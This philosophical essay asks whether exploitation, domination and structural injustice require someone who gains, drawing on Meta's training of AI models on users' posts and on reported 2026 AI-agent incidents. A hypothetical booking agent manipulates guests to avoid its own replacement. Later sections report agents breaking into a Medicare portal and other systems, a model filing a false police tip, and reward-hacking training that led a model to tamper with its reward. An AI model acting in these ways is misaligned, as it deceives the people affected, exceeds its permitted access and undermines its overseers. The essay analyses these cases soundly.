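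A consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta's training before it began, but the court refused on 23 May. European law allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", needs the data to pursue it, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the judges accepted Meta's economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant. They also accepted that synthetic data, which computers generate to imitate real data, would not have worked as well. In Meta's favour, they noted that it removed names and telephone numbers and used only public posts.

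Critics of surveillance capitalism count a company's gain against it, but in the Cologne case over Meta's use of posts to train AI, the gain was part of the legal justification. Meta relied on having a legitimate interest, without which it would have needed consent or another legal ground. Nobody could offer this defence for an AI agent that gathered the same posts for a goal no one endorsed, so in this area of law the lack of a beneficiary makes the collection harder to defend.

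The judges decided in emergency proceedings, which allow only a quick review. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Pesch (2025) argues that their decision was badly wrong. She objects that they gave too much weight to a one-page press release the Irish regulator had issued the night before the hearing. They also never mentioned Llama, the foundation model Meta was training, although the risks depend on how people might use it. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side, told her that the court had suggested starting with posts from only one of Meta's platforms, and that Meta called this impossible. Another group's challenge failed in Schleswig that August because the judges thought the group had waited too long.

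Pesch is most persuasive about the people whom the objection form could not help. If a friend publicly posts your photograph with a caption, you cannot keep it out of the training data yourself. Some of these posts reveal a person's health or religion. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought, though they were not entirely sure, that the legal ban on using such information about third parties would apply only once the person asked for its removal. But people cannot ask for a post to be removed unless they know it exists.

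### One post, two products

Suppose that a woman in Cologne comes home from a wet weekend and writes publicly, in the local dialect, that her tent leaks.

In the circuit Zuboff describes, Meta combines the post with its other records of what the woman reads and clicks, if she has agreed to personalised adverts. Its software raises the estimated chance that she will click on a tent advert from 1 to 4 per cent. A camping shop offers 50 cents a click. If she sees ten such adverts, Meta can expect to earn 20 cents from them instead of 5, so the post is worth about 15 cents to the company. The shop also gains if she buys a tent from it that she would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

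For training, Meta removes direct identifiers and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token. A training program then compares the estimate with what the woman actually wrote, and changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that her choice becomes slightly more probable:

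$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta} \log P_{\theta}(\text{next token} \mid \text{tokens so far})$$

Here $\theta$ represents the parameters and $\eta$ the step size. The symbol $\nabla_{\theta}$ gives the direction of change in the parameters that increases the logarithm of the probability fastest. If the model gave a dialect word for "soaked" a probability of 2 per cent before the step, that might rise to 2.01 per cent afterwards. In practice, the program averages over many texts before each step, so the woman's influence is even smaller.

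Nobody would buy that one adjustment, but a vast number of them give Meta a model that can handle the dialect. This ability is as useful to a tourist from Lisbon as to the woman who wrote the post.

| | Advertising | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta takes | The post and records of her behaviour | The wording of the post |
| What it produces | An estimate of what she will do | A tiny change in a general ability |
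| Who pays | The camping shop | Nobody directly while the assistant is free; otherwise subscribers or business customers |
| Who gains | Meta, and perhaps the shop | Meta, if the model improves; people who use the model |

Meta launched its assistant in Europe as a free service, so at first it had no paying customers to fund the training. Neowin's *Meta will soon start using your chats with its AI* reports that advertising makes up around 98 per cent of the company's revenue, so advertisers like the camping shop were in effect paying for the training. A developer that sells subscriptions depends less on advertisers, and Varoufakis regards subscriptions as a source of ordinary profit.

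The gain from training is also hard to trace to any one person. If Schrems is right that a tenth of Meta's European users would have been enough, the company took posts from the other 360 million for almost no benefit. Meta could answer that a tenth is too few for rare dialects. If 5,000 people post in a dialect, only 500 might consent, and they might all be young. Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether the posts would improve Llama much. Meta wanted the whole collection because it hoped for a gain, but the woman's post was worth more to the company as a clue to her interest in tents.

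Her connection with the post may survive training. Researchers have extracted personal contact details and nearly word-for-word copies of texts from language models, and Pesch warns that a model may also produce false statements about people in its training data. The risk is larger for someone many people write about than for a woman who once complained about a tent, for whom it is probably small.

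### What the surplus is a surplus to

Zuboff's concept of behavioural surplus, the data beyond what a service needs, fits advertising better than training. Lucas, writing in New Left Review, asks what the surplus is surplus to. Google can target adverts with the same search records it used to correct people's spelling, so no separate quantity of data is left over. Commercial use can't be what makes data surplus either, because Zuboff also finds behavioural surplus in China's social credit system, which Lucas points out aims at social control.

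Zuboff could still fairly reply that, even if both uses relied on the same search logs, Google could have corrected spelling without targeting adverts, and a regulator could have banned one use and allowed the other.

That reply is weaker for a trained model. Suppose Meta's assistant helps the woman's neighbour find a campsite through Facebook, while a bank in Madrid pays to use the same model to write letters to its customers. Only the first use improves the service on which the woman posted. But the same parameters are used for both, and nobody could say which part of the change her post made to them was surplus. A regulator could still forbid Meta to serve the bank, but it could not separate the bank's share of the training from the neighbour's.

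The Cologne judges suggested a distinction close to Zuboff's. According to Taylor Wessing, they suggested that a company may need to explain less if training improves the product for which it collected the data, because users are more likely to expect that. Meta planned to market its model independently of Facebook and Instagram. The judges thought users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, when Meta had first said training would start. They still let Meta use older posts, going back to the opening of each account.

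Zuboff could avoid Lucas's objection by defining surplus as data that someone uses for ends other than those of the people who supplied it. This definition would cover the bank's letters, the camping shop's adverts and social credit. But it would exclude data that nobody uses, and her concept would then presuppose someone with an end in view, even if they don't achieve it. It is unclear whether an AI agent's unendorsed goal would count as such an end.

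### Unpaid work

Training AI models resembles Google's unpaid indexing of other people's web pages more than its use of personal data for advertising. In New Left Review, Morozov argues that personal data makes the adverts beside search results more valuable, but that this would not matter if Google had to pay for every page it listed among its top results. Its parent company earned $41 billion in 2020. Morozov counts two sentences on this unpaid indexing in Zuboff's 704-page book.

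Morozov calls the conditions in which Google prospered "information communism", because the company could behave as if nobody owned what it indexed. Training on posts works in much the same way. Advertising uses the complaint about the tent for what it reveals about the woman, whereas training uses it as a piece of writing. Meta copies it along with millions of others, without paying for any of them, to make a product that depends on having them all.

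An index still sends readers to the page, and some publishers earn money from those visits, but an assistant that has picked up the woman's dialect sends nobody to her post. Access to the material also differs. Morozov does not regard Google's index as a source of rent, because any company with enough money could build its own. Facebook posts are harder for outsiders to collect in bulk, even when they are public, so Meta has training material that its rivals cannot easily match. Morozov accepts that such data holdings may earn rent.

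Morozov's argument depends on a beneficiary more than the objections to surveillance do. People who complain about unpaid work are saying that someone else benefited from it. If those posts had not improved Llama, and Meta had abandoned it at a loss, the writers would have had no proceeds to share, but the woman could still complain that Meta never asked her.

### Conversations for both purposes

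The two circuits have since come together in conversations with AI systems. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose adverts and posts for them. It said more than a billion people used Meta AI every month. Neowin explains that someone who chats with the assistant about hiking may then see hiking groups or adverts for related products.

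An advertiser can learn more from such a conversation than from a post. Someone who posts a complaint about a leaking tent may not want a new one, but someone who asks an assistant for a tent under €200 that will survive a week in Scotland has stated a budget, a destination and an intention to buy, so Meta's software has less to infer.

Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* describes the revised policy, under which Facebook collects people's prompts, the answers, the actions they request and their feedback. It uses this material to personalise adverts and to improve Meta's products. Lucas's awkward case, in which the same data serves both purposes, is now ordinary company practice. The question about the tent helps the assistant produce an answer, may help Meta train a later model, and identifies a potential customer for a shop.

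A good assistant attracts more conversations, which improve the adverts, and the advertising revenue pays for the assistant. This looks like Google's early cycle of using search data to improve search, except that advertising is part of it from the start. The cycle also makes the beneficiary easier to identify again, because Meta can earn money from a conversation within minutes, whether or not the conversation improves a model.

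Some of the training material comes from people who never spoke to the assistant. The Facebook policy covers what other people tell the AI about a user. In March 2026 Meta amended its European announcement to clarify that it may train on private messages if anyone in the chat shares them with its AI features. Pesch had found the same exception on the objection form in September 2025. If the woman complains about her tent in a private chat and a friend asks Meta AI to recommend a better one, the friend may have passed her words on for training without either of them thinking about it.

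### A product that can act

An estimate that the woman has a 4 per cent chance of clicking has no effect until someone uses it. Meta's auction software uses it without anyone watching, but the software follows a formula that Meta chose for selling advertising. If the estimate is wrong, the camping shop wastes some money. If Meta stops selling adverts, the estimate remains in a database, where it may still be an intrusion but no longer influences what she sees.

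A trained model also does nothing until someone runs it. But when the model powers an agent, some of the agent's steps may serve an aim that neither the agent's developer nor the company behind the model intended. The abilities that Meta's model gained from people's posts are general, so they work for that aim too.

Suppose a campsite in the Eifel hills handles its bookings with an agent that runs on a copy of a Llama model downloaded by the campsite's software supplier. The agent pursues a goal nobody endorsed, which is to avoid being replaced by a newer version. It writes to past guests in their own dialects, warns them of an invented fault in the new system, and asks them to protest. One guest, a woman whose tent leaked, finds the message friendly and convincing and sends the owner an angry letter. The owner postpones the replacement and keeps paying for software that works against his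 interests.

Meta collected the post, but it earns nothing from the letter and doesn't know about it. The supplier may benefit somewhat from keeping a customer for a few more months, though it would have sold the campsite the new version anyway. The woman's writing contributed very slightly to the fluency that misled her. Filling in Meta's objection form now would not help, because it affects only future training and the supplier already has its copy of the model.

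Meta would lose money if its advertising predictions stopped serving its customers, so it has a reason to notice if that happens. It has much less reason to follow what a downloaded model does at a campsite. The Cologne judges considered what training itself does to people's data and did not weigh this kind of harm either. They reasoned that manipulation or disinformation by the finished model was not yet foreseeable enough to count, and that people could bring separate claims about it. To bring such a claim, the woman would have to sue a campsite owner who had also been deceived, a supplier that had never asked for the messages, or Meta.

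## Whether exploitation and domination need someone who gains

The guest whom the campsite's agent misled would struggle to find anyone to blame. The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought many injustices were like this, because large numbers of people cause them while following accepted rules. If she was right, people can suffer an injustice without a wrongdoer. Critics of algorithmic power, however, tend to speak of exploitation and domination, and it is less clear whether people can suffer those without a wrongdoer.

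### Sandy's eviction

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer. A letting agent goes out of his way to help her, but flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. She can't pay it, and she faces homelessness.

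Young calls what happened to Sandy structural injustice, which she defines as harm that comes to people through structural processes in which many others take part. She doesn't think Sandy is to blame or merely unlucky. Cities like Sandy's predictably have too few affordable homes because of the ordinary decisions of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners. A couple who buy a renovated flat in the city centre may know that such purchases push out poorer tenants, but nobody can show that theirs pushed out Sandy.

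Young's definition doesn't mention gain. But in a passage from her 2011 book, quoted in McKeown's *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* (2024), she describes some people facing deprivation "while others derive significant benefits". *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) also mentions these benefits when it retells Sandy's story. The addition is natural, since the developer probably benefits, but Young's 2003 argument works without it. She calls Sandy's situation unjust because it has social causes and leaves Sandy without a basic element of well-being. Both would still be true if the developer went bankrupt and the building stood empty.

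Maeve McKeown thinks Young pays too little attention to power. She distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice:

- It is pure if nobody intends it, nobody could foresee it and nobody has the capacity to remedy it, short of everyone changing the whole structure.
- It is avoidable if people can foresee it and somebody could remedy it but fails to.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents could remedy it but keep it going on purpose because they benefit.

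McKeown classes Sandy's case as avoidable. Landlords gain from high rents, though not from homelessness itself, and they and the government could change the outcome. She cites Matthew Desmond, who reports in his study of evictions that 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have a lawyer and 90 per cent of tenants don't. A legal aid programme in the South Bronx prevented eviction in 86 per cent of its cases. Her example of deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour, which clothing multinationals help perpetuate by lobbying and setting lax standards for themselves. She doubts that any cases of pure structural injustice exist, though climate change may be one.

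Only the definition of deliberate injustice includes gain, and even there the requirement seems too restrictive. If landlords kept Sandy out of a neighbourhood because they disliked single mothers, and lost rent by doing so, they would be acting as deliberately as any multinational. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown doesn't analyse intention closely enough. Facebook's decision in 2020 not to extend its ranking fix raises the same difficulty about intention. The outrage was avoidable, because staff had foreseen it and had a partial remedy. But Mark Zuckerberg seems to have accepted it to protect engagement, which is different from wanting it.

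The three kinds also don't cover every case. An injustice that everybody can foresee but nobody can stop is neither pure nor avoidable, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control might produce one.

### Three definitions of exploitation

Wertheimer and Zwolinski (2001), in *Exploitation*, define exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them. The victim may gain too. If someone sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert, the water saves her life, and she would rather have it than the money. Alan Wertheimer used the possibility of mutual gain to argue that exploitation need not leave its victim worse off than if there had been no deal. The seller still gets more than he would have in a fair sale, and if he got nothing, it would be hard to say what advantage he had taken.

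The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) reports that most philosophers think exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. It contrasts interns' complaints about long hours and low pay with medical students' complaints about insults from senior staff. The interns may be exploited, because hospitals or patients gain from their work. The students are abused rather than exploited, because nobody gains from the insults in any normal sense. Likewise, an employer who rejects an applicant because of her race wrongs her without exploiting her.

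The entry leaves open whether a sweatshop owner exploits his employees if he works them ruthlessly but what they make turns out to be worthless. If he does, exploitation requires only that someone intend to gain, much as Couldry and Mejias's definition of data requires only that someone aim to profit.

The economist John Roemer starts from the distribution of property. His test, which Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, sets out, asks what would happen if a group left society and took certain things with it. Suppose that ten people live in a valley with ten fields, and that one person can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on one field. One woman owns all the land. The other nine work for her and receive 6 sacks each, so she keeps 36 of the 90 sacks they grow and does no work herself. Roemer would say that she exploits them, because three conditions hold:

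1. If the nine left with an equal share of the land, they would be better off. Each would have a field and 10 sacks instead of 6.
2. If the owner left with an equal share, she would be worse off. She would have one field and at most 10 sacks.
3. If the nine left with only what they own now, which is their labour, she would be worse off. She could work only one field herself.

Now suppose the owner's barn leaks, her 36 sacks rot every year and she lives on her savings. Leaving with one field or losing her workers would no longer make her worse off. The second and third conditions fail, so by this test she doesn't exploit anyone, although the nine still do the same work for the same 6 sacks.

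Under another of Roemer's definitions, though, exploitation needs no gainer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1982 account counts people as exploited if they perform more labour than it took to produce the goods they consume. The nine together perform nine years of labour and eat 54 sacks, which took 5.4 years of labour to grow, so they are exploited whether the owner eats the rest or it rots. But this is far from the ordinary meaning of exploitation. Ferguson thinks Roemer explains the unfairness in exploitation well but says too little about what it is to take advantage of someone. The leaking barn illustrates this, since the nine get a bad deal from which nobody benefits.

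Nicholas Vrousalis rejects Roemer's emphasis on unjust property. In one of his examples, a man finds a woman in a pit and could easily get her out, but first makes her sign a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks this is exploitation even if she had as much property as anyone and fell in through her own carelessness. He defines exploitation as using another person's vulnerability, within a systematic relationship, to extract a net benefit. His slogan for it in *How exploiters dominate* (2019) is "a dividend of servitude".

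Someone can exploit a person without knowing it. If a buyer mistakes a hungry man for an eccentric millionaire and buys his expensive coat for very little, the buyer exploits him by accident. A company could therefore exploit people through software it didn't understand, provided it gained from doing so.

Vrousalis defines the benefit more strictly, as an increase in the exploiter's overall well-being. According to the encyclopedia, someone who takes an unfair profit has exploited the other party even if unforeseen costs then leave the exploiter worse off. The encyclopedia's view is more plausible, because on Vrousalis's definition the East India Company might have stopped exploiting Bengal's cultivators in the years when it lost money.

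### Domination without a profit

The philosopher Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other makes. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes this definition and stresses that having the power is enough. A slaveholder who leaves his slaves alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. The definition doesn't mention gain, so a landlord who could evict a tenant whenever he liked would dominate her even if her rent didn't cover his costs.

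In McKeown's summary, Thomas Wartenberg, another theorist of power, instead holds that domination lasts because the dominant party keeps benefiting from the subordinate one. This causal claim is often true of landlords, but a landlord who kept his power out of habit rather than for gain would still have it.

Gaining from a structure isn't the same as having power in it, either. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's argument that people who get what they want without intervening haven't thereby shown any power. The alarm seller in the port town, for example, prospers from a ranking formula that it can't change.

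According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit and other republicans of his school, who define freedom as the absence of domination, hold that only agents can dominate. Agents include individuals and groups organised to act on shared beliefs and aims. These republicans think laws and customs make domination possible but don't dominate anyone.

Without some such limit, domination would be everywhere. The students in a lecture hall could gang up and drive out the professor, but that doesn't mean they dominate her. To dominate her, they would need to be organised, or at least able to count on one another to join in. A homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet is in a different position, because the diners and staff can expect one another's help in throwing him out.

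Pettit adds that the dominator must be aware of having the power. Someone who carries a gun in his bag without knowing it doesn't dominate the people around him. By this standard, if a company's AI agent secretly kept files on customers, the company wouldn't dominate those customers through the files until it learned the files existed.

Pettit counts a man who points a gun at someone in a park as a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke thinks this depends on the society they live in. If police and courts would punish him, he has only an opportunity, which disappears when a witness turns up. If they routinely ignore attacks on women, he still has power over women when circumstances change, and Gädeke calls only this kind of power "domination". It relies on people who dominate nobody themselves, such as a police officer who never files a report.

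Gädeke also describes systemic domination. A woman in the same society might live and work only with other women, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. She would still live under norms that other people interpret for her and that she can't effectively challenge. Pettit would say she is only at risk of domination, but Gädeke thinks she already suffers it, even though she has no particular master. In her view, systemic domination still depends on people, because the system has no power beyond that of the many people who act within it.

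Other theorists do treat impersonal forces as dominating, including Roberts in his reading of Marx on markets. The entry on domination also mentions warehouses where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who fall behind, and where workers cannot contest these decisions. Republican theorists usually reply that the owners dominate through the algorithm, which is convincing as long as a manager can overrule it.

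### Loss without a taker

Dispossession, one of the charges in the theory of data colonialism, requires that people caused a loss and that the victim had some claim to what she lost, but not that anyone gained. A flood can leave Sandy without a home, but it doesn't dispossess her. If a city demolishes her building for a road it never builds, it has dispossessed her even though nobody has gained. Nor does the city's power have to be unchecked, since a court may have reviewed the demolition order and upheld it.

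The demolished building and Arun's example of the seafaring town rebuilt without piers both count against the possible objection that "dispossess" implies a taker who ends up with the thing.

| Term | Needs someone who gains? | Needs someone with unchecked power? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation as unfair advantage (Wertheimer and Zwolinski) | Yes | No |
| Exploitation by Roemer's test of leaving society | Yes | No |
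| Exploitation by Roemer's count of labour | No | No |
| Exploitation as a form of domination (Vrousalis) | Yes | Needs power over the victim, though the exploiter may be forced to use it |
| Domination by an agent (Pettit) | No | Yes |
| Systemic domination (Gädeke) | No | No, but people must uphold the norms |
| Dispossession | No | No |
| Structural injustice (Young) | No | No |

A critic who calls a ranking system exploitative is therefore usually claiming that someone gains from it, and evidence could refute that claim. If it turns out that nobody gains, the critic can still say that the system dominates people, but that claim needs different evidence, about who can interfere with whom and what would stop them.

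### Automated influence, one person at a time and all together

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar apply some of these terms to companies that use AI to analyse people's data and then try to shape their behaviour. They distinguish interactional criticism, which looks at how a company treats each person, from structural criticism, which looks at the social arrangements that result from all these interactions. They think structural criticism is stronger for every complaint they examine.

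Benn and Lazar test for exploitation by asking whether one party uses a large advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms the other would otherwise have refused. An individual user has a weak complaint, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. They compare that data to a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, where the piece has many duplicates. A collector who buys a full set of pieces cheaply and then pays to assemble it hasn't obviously exploited any one seller.

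Users as a group have a better complaint than a single user does. Together they supply something extremely valuable, and they would demand more for it if they could bargain collectively. The companies also gain knowledge and the power to decide how to use it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, governments could get useful location data only on the companies' terms. Structural criticism therefore still has a beneficiary here, but it is an industry that gains a fortune from all users rather than a company that gains a trivial amount from one.

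Benn and Lazar doubt that online adverts change many individual decisions, but they worry about what they call stochastic manipulation, in which a small effect on each person adds up across a population. For example, a campaign that shows a message to two million voters and changes one vote in 500 has changed 4,000 votes, which can decide a close election. Their main objection is that a few people acquire this much power over everyone else, and it would still apply if the campaign lost the election and its money.

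They add that people stop trusting one another's opinions when they believe others are being manipulated, even if that belief is exaggerated. This harm can occur even if nobody gains and no attempt at manipulation succeeds.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is legitimacy. Companies have acquired a kind of power over the public that only users' consent could justify, and individual consent can't justify it. A company may be able to train a predictive model on data from a fifth of its users and apply it to everyone, so a person who withholds her data gains little privacy. Most solutions would also strengthen either the companies or governments, which already have too much power.

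That account persuasively explains why removing the profit wouldn't be enough, but it assumes that somebody holds the power and could be asked to justify it. Benn and Lazar note that even the designers of these algorithms barely understand them. A company can at least answer for choosing to run such a system, but if nobody could stop it, the public would have nobody to grant authority to or refuse it.

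### Software in the place of the exploiter

The campsite's agent used one guest's trust to avoid being replaced, and it succeeded. Whether it exploited her depends on what counts as a gain.

The best support for saying that the agent exploited people comes from the philosopher Allen Buchanan's definition of exploitation, which the encyclopedia quotes. It includes harmful uses of a person "for one's own advantage or for the sake of one's own ends". An agent can have ends in the same limited sense that it can have goals. Human exploiters don't always enrich themselves either. Someone who underpays desperate workers and gives all the proceeds to a church serves her own ends, and most people would still say she exploits them.

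On Vrousalis's definition, the agent would need well-being that could increase. A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees does what it is set to do, but it is no better off. An agent is far more capable, but capability alone doesn't settle whether anything is good or bad for it. According to the encyclopedia, it is implausible that social systems themselves gain from the vulnerability they create. An AI agent is more like an individual than a housing market is, so this doesn't rule out that the agent benefits, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it does.

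The agent's supplier gained a few more months of fees without using the guest's trust. The agent did use that trust, but may have gained nothing. Vrousalis's definition requires the same party to do both. So unless the agent has interests of its own, the guest wasn't exploited, and "deception" is probably the better word.

An AI agent could more easily dominate people than exploit them, since domination doesn't require the dominator to have well-being. Republican theorists accept that companies can dominate people because companies are organised to act on beliefs and aims, whether or not they feel anything. An AI system seems to meet much the same standard if it can interfere in people's choices, keeps track of what it can do to them and faces no effective check.

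Gädeke's theory offers two reasons for doubt. The first is that she treats domination as a denial of status, and status as a practice between humans. She explicitly sets aside a deity or an alien so powerful that it could control people without anyone's support. Present AI agents do depend on human support, because companies host them and staff act on what they produce. The second reason is that the campsite agent's power is insecure, like that of the mugger in a well-policed park, because it ends when the owner reads the outgoing messages.

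When a benefits office rejects applicants because of a model's score, the score's power over them is secure because every other part of the system requires it and officials accept it. Gädeke could call this domination without deciding whether the model is an agent. Her account would be harder to use if no officials remained and only software applied the score, because it traces a system's power to the people who act within it.

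A simpler objection is that whoever can switch an agent off is the real dominator and the agent is only a tool. This is right when the owner knows what the agent can do. But an owner who doesn't know fails to meet Pettit's awareness condition, so either the agent dominates people or nobody does. Saying that nobody does is awkward for a theory about being at another's mercy, because the people affected are just as exposed as before. It seems better to accept that some software could dominate people, though perhaps without the contempt that people resent in human masters.

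Benn and Lazar's account of manipulation divides in a similar way. They say a manipulator undermines a person's ability to decide for herself and also treats her as an inferior. The campsite's agent undermined its guest's ability to decide, but it is doubtful whether it could treat the guest as an inferior.

### Who has to answer for it

If the agent neither exploits nor dominates, Young's account of responsibility might seem to apply. She contrasts her model with the liability model, which assigns responsibility to someone whose actions caused the harm and who was at fault. The liability model does not work in Sandy's case because too many people contributed to her trouble for anyone to trace it to a particular decision.

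The campsite has almost the opposite problem. A record of the agent's actions could show exactly which message misled the guest and when it was sent, but the cause is a program that can't pay damages and that nobody would put on trial. Browne (2024), in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, suggests that untraceability could be the defining feature of structural injustice, and that a structural injustice can become one where somebody is at fault. On her view, a supplier with a complete record of what its agent did would have trouble calling the result structural.

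The supplier might still not have been at fault if it tested the agent carefully and found no problems. Young's model would still give it a responsibility, because she holds that people who contribute to an unjust process share a responsibility to change it together, even when they aren't to blame. She suggests that they think about their part in terms of connection, power, privilege and interest. Privilege is of little help when nobody has gained. Connection would still pick out the supplier, the campsite owner and the company that trained the model, and power would put most of the burden on whoever can alter or withdraw the agent. *Structural Responsibility* likewise derives people's duties from their positions, and argues that they should use those positions to disrupt whatever keeps an unjust structure going.

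McKeown goes further and blames people who have the capacity to remedy an injustice and fail to use it. Before the campsite owner knew about the messages, he had the power to stop them but no particular reason to. Suppose he now reads them and leaves the agent running until the end of the season, because changing the booking system in July would be a nuisance. He has gained very little, and may even be paying more than he would for a new system. By McKeown's definition, the deception of the next guest is avoidable, and the owner is to blame for it.

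## AI agents that acted against their developers' wishes in 2026

The campsite's agent is invented, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported real agents that had entered other people's systems, or used them in ways nobody at either company wanted. Most of the harm was slight, but the reports contain enough detail to examine who gained and whether the agents had aims of their own.

### The Medicare portal

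Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI was using such research to train and evaluate its models, and the agent ran without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures on the country's public health insurance, and broke in after the service refused it some information.

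According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, but that there is no evidence it saw patient records. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that the portal contained private information, which seems true only in the sense that some of its files were not public.

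Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach at the time. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI began to review billions of earlier runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

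On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then apologised to members of parliament.

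The burden fell mainly on Australian officials. Security analysts worked overnight to confirm the flaw, and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

### The false tip in Philadelphia

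Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of conduct by its Claude models: running commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that a website kept behind an access token or a fee, and exceeding the limits of their own tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

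The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing tasks on random webpages when it came to one about an unsolved murder. At 11.27 that evening, it wrote in the tip form that it might have information, and falsely claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reproduces the text. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

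The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it. If one had, detectives might have spent days searching for a person from an invented sighting, or suspected someone who happened to fit the description. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

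Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also ended live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Forbidden means and goals of the agent's own

An agent that breaks a rule may be using a forbidden means to complete the task its developer set, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. Its later behavior shows which. For example, suppose an agent has to find last year's spending on asthma drugs, and the figure is on a server it is not allowed to access. If the agent cares only about the task, it has no reason to break in once somebody emails it the figure. If it wants access to the server for some other purpose, it will break in anyway, and it might never look up the spending.

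By this test, the Medicare agent was very probably using forbidden means. It went to places that held the statistics it needed. OpenAI found no evidence that it had obtained passwords or kept its access, either of which would have helped with almost any longer plan.

The more serious break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July also suggest that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, not gain access for their own purposes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), an OpenAI agent entered a third party's system because it held information related to the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. An unreleased Anthropic model, unable to reach its fictional target in a cybersecurity exercise, scanned about 9,000 others and compromised a real company's application. It stopped when it identified the account it had reached as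 unconnected to the exercise, which would not have been a reason to stop if it had been collecting access for its own purposes.

The false tip is harder to classify. Anthropic's October report classes most of the conduct it covers as "persistence", which Fortune quotes Anthropic as defining as working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task can't be completed as given. But nothing had blocked Claude in Philadelphia. It had to make up a task and made up a bad one, a mistake much like that of an office trainee who is told to practise filling in forms and then posts one. The aim was Claude's own in the sense that no human thought of sending the police a tip. But Claude came up with it because the assignment called for an aim, and there is no sign that it had any further interest in the murder.

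Training can also turn a means into a goal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts an exercise many times, and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating if a flaw in the exercise rewards it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 exercises with such flaws. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

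Nobody at Anthropic wanted the model in the experiment to value a high score for its own sake, apart from the task. The model therefore had something close to an unendorsed goal, although it learned that goal in training. Anthropic suspects that flawed exercises contributed to the July incidents too. At the end of August, it still didn't know how far its models had understood that the systems they attacked were real.

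The Medicare breach can't show whether OpenAI's agent was trying to find an answer or earn a score, because the right answer would presumably have earned the score. The two goals would lead to different behavior only if a wrong answer scored better or the agent could change the score directly.

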